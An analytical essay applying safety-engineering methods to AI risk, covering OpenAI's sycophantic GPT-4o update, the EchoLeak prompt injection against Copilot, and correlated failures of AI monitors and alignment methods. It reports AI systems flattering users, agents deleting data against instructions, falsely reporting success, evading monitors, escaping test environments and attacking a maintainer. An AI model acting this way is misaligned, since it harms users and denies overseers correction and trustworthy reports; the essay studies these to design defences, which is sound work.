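An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is a useful case because OpenAI published a detailed account of how it went wrong. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed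 the company's checks. OpenAI did not present its account as an STPA, but it contains most of the information needed for one.

**Losses** are outcomes that the people concerned consider unacceptable, such as a user coming to harm after acting on the chatbot's encouragement, or people no longer trusting its answers.

**Hazards.** The hazardous state is that ChatGPT endorses users' harmful beliefs or plans in order to please them. The worst-case surroundings in Leveson's definition might be a user in a mental health crisis who has nobody else to ask. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that ChatGPT must not endorse such beliefs or plans. A second constraint is that, if the first fails, OpenAI must notice and stop the behaviour before anyone comes to harm.

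**Control structure.** OpenAI does not name its teams, but its account implies at least three controllers.

| Controller | What it can do | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| People who train the model | Choose which signals training rewards, and how much each counts | Test scores; users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| People who approve launches | Release or withhold an update | Prepared tests; a trial with a small number of users; comments from expert testers |
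| People who run the service | Change the model's standing instructions; restore an earlier version | Early usage; user feedback; internal signals |

**Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table covers two of the actions.

| Question | Releasing an update | Restoring the earlier version |
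|---|---|---|
| Not done | OpenAI withholds an update that would fix a dangerous fault | OpenAI leaves a sycophantic model in use |
| Done | OpenAI releases a sycophantic model | The earlier version has a worse fault |
| Wrong time or order | OpenAI releases the update before testing it for sycophancy | OpenAI acts after users have followed harmful advice |
| Wrong duration | The release reaches everyone before early users' reactions can stop it | The change stops halfway, leaving some users with the faulty model |

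**Scenarios.** The last step is to ask why competent people would take an unsafe action. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

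The people who approved the launch also had poor information. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other tests generally looked good. Users in the trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial, like the training, counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a user who enjoyed flattery could favour it in both. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update.

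OpenAI had also not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The service's operators reacted fairly quickly. They watched the early results for two days, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been available to all users for several days.

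No single part clearly failed in this case. The ratings recorded what users liked, the trial measured their reactions and the testers noticed something wrong. A good FMEA team might still have listed "ratings favour agreeable answers" as a failure mode, so the chain-of-events methods might have caught the problem. But a team that examined each change separately could have approved them all, much as OpenAI did.

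OpenAI restored the old model, which fixed only this update. Its main response was to change its controls, which could help with later updates too. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and block a launch over bad behaviour even when trials with users looked good. For some launches, it also planned an earlier trial with volunteers.

The analysis looks easier in hindsight than it would have been in April 2025, when an analyst would have had many other hazards to consider. But OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

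### Trials of STPA on AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the full method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for research. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, which might send confidential code to outsiders. Tomek Korbak and co-authors had already sketched an argument that safeguards could make such an agent safe to use, so Mylius could look for causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit.

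Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards, focused on one and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. Some causes were technical. For example, a command to clear the agent's memory could fail because of a bug, and nothing in the system checked that it had worked. Others were organisational. Staff might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because managers wanted the research finished, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to pass suspicious work. This requires both an auditor who is open to persuasion and a channel for the agent to reach them, so analysing either one alone could miss it.

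Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The trial makes this plausible, but it wasn't a fair comparison of methods. The earlier sketch did not aim to be complete, and no second team analysed the same company using another method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Still, the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned only workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts for identifying hazards, so almost any systematic method would have been an addition.

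Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, then studied coding agents that AI companies use internally. They modelled a generic company from public documents and combined STPA with two related methods, one of which looks for gaps in a plan. The documents assigned authority to expand a model's use but not to reduce it. They also mentioned pausing a model and reporting incidents without specifying who would do either. The companies may have settled these matters privately, but outsiders can't check.

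The STPA found that an order to shut down an agent could come too late because the warning or the decision took too long. The third method, functional resonance analysis, is used to study how a well-designed system can deteriorate in ordinary use. Staff might grant more and more exceptions to an agent's permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents submit more code. Each decision could be reasonable, but the same pressures lead to all of them, so several safeguards could weaken together. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

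A test of the model alone would not reveal any of these problems. However, Carlucci and colleagues did not establish that the problems occur in real companies, and they note that other analysts might draw a different control structure from the same documents. They also declined to rank the problems, because they had no data on how often each might happen or how much harm it would do.

The staff time required is another obstacle. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is little time for a large company, but it still takes skilled people away from other tasks. Language models could do some of the work. Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest scenarios, but warned that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the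 Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such AI-assisted tools. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call and a safety report issued with unresolved errors.

AI also complicates the idea of a control structure, in which controllers act on the system below them. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* points out that a capable AI agent can also act on any of its controllers. It could deceive a user, sabotage research, evade monitoring or influence the politicians who write the rules. Loss of control may then be a series of breaches, each making the next easier, with no single decisive moment. Even harmless-looking automation could contribute, because a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who might question a bad decision or report it.

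The essay's author did some of this risk modelling at AISI in 2024, starting from a general diagram in Leveson's book. The essay offers no measurements, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than for judging how likely such a breakdown is. It also identifies a limit of the methods. Functional resonance analysis, for example, assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate that assumption.

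### Using the formula within a system

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept much of the system view. They call safety "an emergent property", meaning that it arises from interactions among many parts. They also object to asking every researcher to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure, because indirect causes matter too. Yet their paper still divides risk into the formula's three factors of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

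These positions conflict if engineers can fix each factor separately. *Safety* goes further and says a model can't be unsafe by itself, since harm arises only when software affects its surroundings. On that view, even an "inherent hazard" depends on the system around the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation notional, which weakens the conflict, but they don't explain how to use the two ideas together.

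One sensible approach is to use the formula to think of measures and the system view to check whether they would work. For the GPT-4o update, measures based on the formula could include giving user ratings less weight in training (hazard), releasing the update to 1% of users first (exposure) and directing people in a crisis to human help (vulnerability).

At 500 million weekly users, a 1% release would reach about 5 million people, and stopping there would cut exposure by 99%. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, and their favorable ratings helped persuade it to launch. A 1% release judged by the same ratings would probably have led to the same full release a little later. A staged release would reduce exposure only if someone looked for sycophancy during the first stage and had the authority to stop the second. The measure for people in a crisis has a similar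 weakness, because a sycophantic model might agree with a user who insists that nothing is wrong.

This approach works best for a known hazard and a measure that mostly affects one factor, such as building a chemical plant far from a town. It is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the measure, as when the water company dismissed its operators. The analyst then has to estimate all the factors again.

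The approach helps least when the hazard comes from an interaction. The formula starts from a hazard, and none of the changes to GPT-4o looked like one on its own. An analyst would have had to study how the changes worked together before applying the formula.

STPA can give a company a long list of problems without ranking which to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking to people inside the companies, who have records of past incidents. Those people would have to estimate how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do, and they could use the formula's factors to break that estimate down.

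## One AI model as source of danger, thing at risk and safeguard

An AI model can be the hazard, the element at risk or the safeguard. It can harm people, attackers can mislead it, and companies use it to check what other models do. In a flood, these roles are separate. The river is the hazard, the town is the element at risk and the levee is the safeguard. A flooded town doesn't become a hazard to its neighbours, and engineers can raise the levee without changing the river.

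### A misled assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that searches a worker's emails and files to answer questions and draft documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question from the employee, it could follow the instructions and send confidential information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

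Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it looks up as one body of text, and can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, reports that Microsoft's classifier, a separate model meant to detect and block such messages, did not catch this one. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, so the case shows only what an attacker could have done.

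Attackers have since tried the same general approach. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes fraudulent emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

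In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot was first the element at risk and then the hazard. An analyst can describe this by applying the risk formula twice.

| Step | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email misleads Copilot | An email with hidden instructions | How much outside text Copilot reads | How readily Copilot follows instructions in that text |
| Copilot leaks data | A misled Copilot | Which files Copilot can open | How much damage the leaked data can do |

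Copilot's vulnerability in the top row helps determine how often the hazard in the bottom row occurs. Robustness research that made Copilot harder to mislead would therefore reduce both Copilot's vulnerability and the company's hazard. Multiplying all six entries together would count the same weakness twice.

The classifier is also at risk, because it has to read the attacker's email to judge it. Unlike a river pressing on a levee, an attacker can look for weak points in the safeguard, and can try to mislead both the assistant and the classifier with the same email.

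### A more capable model in every role

Companies often replace an older model with a more capable one, and if they use the new model in several roles, the replacement can change several risk factors at once. The new model may be harder to mislead and better at checking other models, but it can also do more damage if someone misleads it.

Suppose attackers send a company's AI agent 10,000 messages with hidden instructions in a year. The agent follows 1% of them, or 100. A second copy of the same model checks the agent's actions and misses 20% of the harmful ones, which leaves 20 leaks. The company then installs a better model, gives it access to more sensitive files, and loses three times as much from each leak.

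| Case | Messages that mislead the agent | Share the checker misses | Leaks | Cost per leak | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 20% | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| New model resists and checks better | 50 | 10% | 5 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| New model resists better but checks no better | 50 | 20% | 10 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| New model resists better, but its checker misses many of the same messages | 50 | 40% | 20 | $30,000 | $600,000 |

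In the last case, the checker may still perform well on average. But the 50 messages that mislead a strong agent are likely to be unusually convincing, and may also mislead a checker built from the same model.

The strongest evidence is for the growth in dangerous abilities. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws, as well as 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Such systems can help defenders, but an attacker could use the same ability. As in the example, the amount of damage depends on what people let a model access.

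The evidence on checking is mixed, and a larger model is not necessarily a better checker. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) asked several models to decide whether an agent's proposed actions were safe. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 72 of 560 dangerous actions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 49. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, but it raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 18 for Opus and 13 for Haiku.

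More capable models plausibly resist hidden instructions better, since they may more often recognise that they shouldn't take orders from a document. But a model that is better at following instructions might also carry out an attacker's more competently. Developers can measure how often a given model falls for an attack, but a drop in that rate may come from special training rather than greater capability. The combined effect of the three changes, which determines the total cost in the example, is still conjecture.

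### Holes in the same place

The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason popularized in accident research, represents each safeguard as a slice of cheese. The holes are conditions in which the safeguard fails. An accident happens only when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the model to their four areas and call it "highly simplified".

Adding safeguards helps only if they have different weaknesses. Hendrycks and Mazeika list two design principles that are easy to confuse. Redundancy means using similar components so that no single failure is fatal, while defence in depth means layering several defences so that one can stop what another misses. Similar components protect against random breakdowns, but they are likely to share weaknesses.

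Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of those actions. If instead a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness that all three share, that weakness alone lets through 1% of dangerous actions. The safeguards' separate failures let through about another 0.07%, for a total of about 1.1%, roughly ten times the rate with independent failures.

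Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the shared weakness without changing each safeguard's overall miss rate would reduce the total to about 0.6%. In this example, a company would gain more from finding out what its three safeguards have in common than from buying a fourth.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out all but one of the 13 emergency diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, because the generators or the electrical equipment they needed were within reach of the water. Having so many generators protected the plant against a mechanical fault in one of them, but not against a flood.

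Nuclear engineers have used a simple model of such failures since the 1970s. Its main quantity, the beta factor, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its counterparts. In the example of the three safeguards, beta is 0.1. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates shared and independent failures in the same way. For two safeguards:

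Chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the chance of a shared failure that defeats both safeguards, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails when no shared failure occurs. When q₁ and q₂ are small, their product is tiny, so even a small c can account for most of the risk. Designers can reduce c by using different technologies, measurements and power supplies for each safeguard.

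Safeguards can also fail together without a shared defect, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem uses a formula from software engineering for a builder that introduces flaws and a checker that looks for them:

Chance that a flaw escapes = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss more flaws on the tasks where the builder makes more mistakes. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder introduces a flaw in 2% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones, and the checker misses flaws at the same two rates. Both rates average 10%, so if they were independent, 1% of tasks would have a flaw that the checker missed. The actual figure is 1.64%, because most undetected flaws are in the hard tasks.

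In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had human programmers independently write 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of different language models are. They could not simply count agreements, since two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would both be right on 81% by chance. Their measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

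Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It gives 0 to models that agree only as much as independent ones would, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Greater capability may therefore improve each safeguard but make the safeguards less independent of one another.

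They also had nine models judge answers by 39 models, without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After they controlled for the judged models' accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

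The study doesn't explain why mistakes become more alike or prove that similarity makes judges favour some models. To test whether similarity has this effect, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem. Multiple-choice questions are also unlike most work people give models.

Other studies found the same overlap in different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known link, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

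Taking a vote among such models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote those that were right.

Taking an exam or making a forecast is still very different from catching a dangerous action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers of defence but nobody states how much protection a layer adds. Yang's experiment provides some numbers, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as commands that could delete a database or publish a password. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block. The checkers were four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules that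 looked for particular patterns in the text.

| Checkers | Missed separately | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two Claude models missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time, much more than the tenth assumed in the example of three safeguards. Adding a third Claude model, Sonnet, reduced joint misses only from 5.2% to 4.6%.

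Using a model from another company helped little. GPT-5.5 missed only 8 of the 560 dangerous actions, but Haiku also missed 6 of those 8, while the fixed rules caught 6 of the 8. These numbers are small, and a request for human review counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 made 47 such requests on dangerous actions, so without human reviewers it would have let 55 through.

A safeguard's score on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the combined system. Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the rules, which reduced their misses by about a fifth, but the combined system caught nothing new because the models had already caught those actions.

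The result for fixed rules needs some caution because their designers had already adjusted them using two of the three collections of actions in the test. On the third, which covered an area the rules were not written for, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. Yang detected no link between the rules' misses and the models' misses, but had too little data to establish that they were independent. The experiment also had no attacker who could study the rules and write an action that none of them matched.

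Yang also could not determine how much of the models' overlap came from a shared way of reasoning. Hard cases accounted for between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method of analysis. Dangerous actions get past the company's checkers whether the cause is shared reasoning or hard cases, but if the cases are hard, replacing one model with another is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Alignment methods that fail together

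Safety methods within a single layer of defence may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven ways of making models safe with seven conditions in which such methods might fail. It begins with a similar calculation. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail at once only once in 10 billion times. If they always failed together, they would all fail 10% of the time, the same rate as a single method.

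Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third trains a strong model on a weaker one's answers. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail in the same five conditions:

- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares human goals.
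- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

A company that used all three methods would have three safeguards but perhaps only a little more protection than one of them provides.

Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, complemented each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on people being able to judge the answers, but it might fail on a model that learned to deceive early. Dung and Mai concluded that the two methods together avoided almost every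 condition on the list. The main exception was that good behaviour might not carry over to new situations.

Their ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. The table and the text also disagree in places. Iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, is free of the risks of deception and collusion in the table but may be prone to both according to the text. The overlap among the three common methods is more convincing, because all three adjust a finished model using feedback on its answers. It would take an experiment to show how often they fail together.

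Methods can also be more alike than their designers intended. Researchers proposed unlearning, a way of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, as an additional safeguard, but Goel and colleagues cite research which found that it worked much like training a model to refuse requests.

The study covers only methods within alignment, so it can't show whether alignment fails together with monitoring or robustness. But some conditions could affect more than one area. If a company used copies of a deceptive model to monitor one another, the copies might cooperate against the company, and the alignment failure would then cause monitoring to fail too.

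### Separating the roles

A company doesn't have to use one model for everything. It can check a model with a different model, with ordinary software or with people, and Ghanem considers all three.

Using different models helps somewhat. Ghanem describes a 2026 repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which AI coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the original program. Many versions failed together where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but letting three versions vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, with 12 models and 224 problems, a vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail independently, because developers train on much of the same public text.

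Ordinary software is more promising where engineers can state exactly what it should prevent. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade any changes. The agent's maker responded by automatically separating test data from live data. A permission setting that blocks deletion works whether or not the agent follows its instructions. But software covers only what its programmers thought of, as the rules' 52.9% miss rate shows. EchoLeak also got past ordinary software safeguards, so using different kinds of safeguard did not by itself stop someone who worked to get past each one.

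Unlike models and software, people can decide whether the rule itself is right. A program that correctly enforces a bad rule will pass every check against that rule. But people can stop judging independently. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. Asking reviewers to form a judgement before they see the machine's answer makes them less likely to rely too much on that answer.

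People are also too slow to approve every action. Ghanem suggests that they set limits in advance, letting a system act quickly when someone could undo the result and requiring it to wait for approval otherwise. This doesn't suit a leak, since nobody can undo it once an outsider has read the document.

The reply is strongest for a model combined with ordinary software, in areas the software covers. Yang measured a gain there, although without an attacker. Ghanem's broader claim, that models from one family would fail together as builders, defenders and testers of the same software, is still a hypothesis, but the studies of pairs of models and of voting programs make the claim likely enough that a company should measure how often its own safeguards fail together.

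However, Copilot was both the element at risk and the hazard, with or without a separate checker. The same is true of any assistant that reads strangers' emails and can open confidential files. A company could divide the work between two models, one that reads outside email but can't open those files, and one that can open them but never receives text from outside. This would follow the principle of separation of duties, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend so that no agent can misuse a system on its own. But neither model could then answer a customer's email using the company's records, which is one reason to have such an assistant.

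## What multiplying the factors assumes

In the EchoLeak attack, an analyst who multiplied every entry would count Copilot's weakness twice. Multiplication can also mislead when the analyst applies the risk formula only once. Hendrycks writes the formula in full as a sum over hazardous events, with h standing for each event:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

For a slippery floor, P(h) is the chance that a person walking on it slips. Severity depends on the floor's material, since marble does more damage than carpet. Probability and exposure together determine how likely an accident is, while severity and vulnerability determine how much harm it does.

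A common extension divides by the ability to cope. In the shorter notation of Hendrycks and Mazeika:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Hendrycks warns that the longer equation isn't mathematically rigorous. It is meant to show that increasing any of the multiplied factors increases the risk, and that reducing any of them to zero eliminates it. But Hendrycks also recommends using risk equations to compare risks quantitatively, and AI systems often violate the assumptions behind such comparisons.

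### Telling the factors apart

The textbook's worked example is proxy gaming, in which a system increases a measurable stand-in for a goal without furthering the goal. Hendrycks suggests measures for each factor, but most of them would fit another factor too.

| Measure | Factor in the textbook | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for signs of gaming and flag them early | Exposure | Hazard, if developers use the warning to retrain the system |
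| Make the system want the real goal | Hazard | None that is obvious |
| Limit the system's power | Hazard | Exposure, because the system can reach less |
| Make the proxy more accurate | Vulnerability | Hazard, because the system has less to exploit |
| Make the system more robust | Vulnerability | Hazard, because the system makes fewer harmful errors |
| Depend less on AI | Vulnerability | Exposure, because the system makes fewer decisions |

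Limiting a system's power fits under exposure at least as well as under hazard. An agent without access to other teams' files may be just as inclined to delete them, but it can't. A more accurate proxy arguably belongs under hazard, since it changes what the system tries to do. For these two measures, the alternative classification is probably better than the textbook's.

The choice of which factor a measure reduces doesn't affect the total, as long as each measure counts only once. Suppose a company halves the number of accounts that its AI agent can change. If the safety team records this as half the hazard and the operations team records it as half the exposure, the calculated risk falls to a quarter, although the actual risk has only halved. The choice also determines which research area a measure belongs to, because each area is said to lower a particular factor.

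Analysts can avoid double counting by defining the factors as steps in a sequence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that, for natural hazards, vulnerability is a conditional probability, the chance that protective systems fail if the event happens. For an AI agent, the steps could be the chance that it tries to delete the wrong file, the chance that its permissions let it do so if it tries, and the harm if it succeeds. Tighter permissions then clearly belong to the second step.

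Different analysts can still choose different steps. The risk analyst Stanley Kaplan recounts in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that a Society for Risk Analysis committee set up to define "risk" gave up after four years and suggested that authors use their own definitions but explain them.

### Hazard and exposure that rise together

Suppose a company runs ten AI agents and scores each one's hazard and exposure relative to a routine agent. Nine do routine work and score 1 on both. The tenth does difficult engineering work. It is ten times as likely to take a dangerous shortcut in that work and needs access to ten times as many systems, so it scores 10 on both.

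The average hazard and the average exposure are both 1.9, so their product is 3.6. But the tenth agent's product is 100 and the others' are 1 each, so the average product is 10.9. The company would underestimate its risk by a factor of three if it multiplied the averages. The difference of 7.3 is the covariance of hazard and exposure. Covariance also raises the number of flaws that a builder and a checker both miss on hard tasks.

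An error like this can change which risk looks worse. If a second company's ten agents all score 2 for hazard and 2 for exposure, its average product is 4. Multiplying averages makes the second company look riskier (4 against 3.6), although the first company's risk is nearly three times as high. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, cite the possibility of reversed rankings as a reason not to set priorities with this kind of product.

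Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. Suppose the first company gives its most dangerous agent only routine access and gives the widest access to a safe agent. The averages are still 1.9 each, but the average product is only 2.8. Anthropic did something similar when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and separate averages would hide the benefit of that restriction.

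Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains a proof by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, reports that tables combining probability and severity can also rank risks less accurately than a random choice if severity tends to fall as probability rises. The US military standard uses a table of this kind. AI failures plausibly follow this pattern, since wrong answers are common and mostly do little harm, while catastrophes are rare.

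Multiplying first and averaging afterwards gives the correct 10.9, but it requires hazard and exposure figures for the same agent in the same job. A developer may measure how often a model cheats while each customer decides what the model can access, so nobody has both figures. The National Research Council likewise concludes that if the factors in terrorism risk depend on one another, analysts have to estimate their joint probability and can't use the simple product.

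### Hazards that make each other worse

The sum in the full formula treats each hazard separately. In the Gray Swan test where an agent deleted another team's file and finished without reporting it, two hazards occurred together, and the failure to report made the deletion harder to repair.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks in a year. They wrongly delete a file in 100 of them, and each deletion costs $1,000 because staff have to restore the file from a backup. They falsely report success in 1,000 tasks, and each false report costs $100 because somebody has to redo the work. Each hazard costs $100,000, for a total of $200,000 a year.

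Now suppose that half the deletions come with a false report. Nobody notices those 50 until the backups have expired, and each costs $100,000. The total is about $5.1 million, more than 25 times the sum of the separate estimates. An analyst who studied each hazard separately would miss most of the loss, even with correct figures for both.

Adding risks can also overstate the total. If two unrelated hazards each have a 10% chance of bankrupting a company this year, the chance that at least one will is 19%, rather than the 20% that adding gives. The difference is small here and even smaller for rare events, so interactions that increase the damage are usually the more serious problem.

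Hendrycks limits the sum to independent hazards, which excludes the two in this example. An analyst can keep the sum by treating "deleted and reported", "falsely reported without a deletion" and "deleted and falsely reported" as three different events. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hazards. The 18 hazards on Mylius's list for a hypothetical AI company have 262,143 combinations, including each hazard on its own. Most don't matter, but analysts can't use the formula to find those that do, whereas they can use STPA to look for dangerous interactions.

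### Exposure that doesn't stay at zero

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. The textbook's example is a shark, which poses no risk if nobody goes into the water. In *How not to think about risk*, Swords applies the same reasoning to a contaminated swamp in New Hampshire. A company had cleaned the site until a child could safely eat small amounts of dirt there on 70 days a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted another $9.3 million of work to raise this to 245 days, but no children lived near the swamp.

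Low exposure is a good reason not to spend the money, as long as nobody later builds houses there and the chemicals stay where they are. An AI agent with internet access can restore exposure itself by looking for people it has lost contact with, which a shark can't do once a swimmer has left the water.

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The Decoder reports that the agent then researched Shambaugh's background and published an article attacking his character. The rejection led the agent to seek more contact with him, when it should have ended their contact. In the account reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the agent as acting autonomously. Its owner was unknown, so outsiders could not easily check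 how much a person had directed it.

An agent can't harm people it can't reach, but exposure won't necessarily stay where people set it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face started in an isolated environment.

Entering a zero also removes information from the analysis. If an agent escapes from its test environment once in 1,000 runs, the developer can expect about ten escapes in 10,000 runs, but an analyst who rounds the chance down to zero will calculate no risk. The analyst will also get zero for an agent ten times as dangerous. Keeping the estimate at 0.001 would show that the second agent needs a stronger environment.

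### Attackers who respond to defences

The US government has used a similar product for terrorism. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page, describes it as a widely used approach:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In this formula, "threat" is the probability of an attack, not the attacker. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the resulting loss.

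In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objects that multiplying the factors leaves out correlations between them, that the resulting risks can't be added together, that the numbers are ambiguous, and that the results can't be used to find the best way to divide a budget among defences. Cox also argues that analysts shouldn't treat the probability of an attack as fixed, because attackers adapt to what they learn. This last objection doesn't apply to earthquakes, because strengthening a city's buildings doesn't change where earthquakes strike.

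Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the defenders' own analysis changes the risk. Analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to succeed. The attacker chooses the middle one, so the attacks the analysts thought most likely never happen. A different attacker might choose whichever attack the analysts think most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true.

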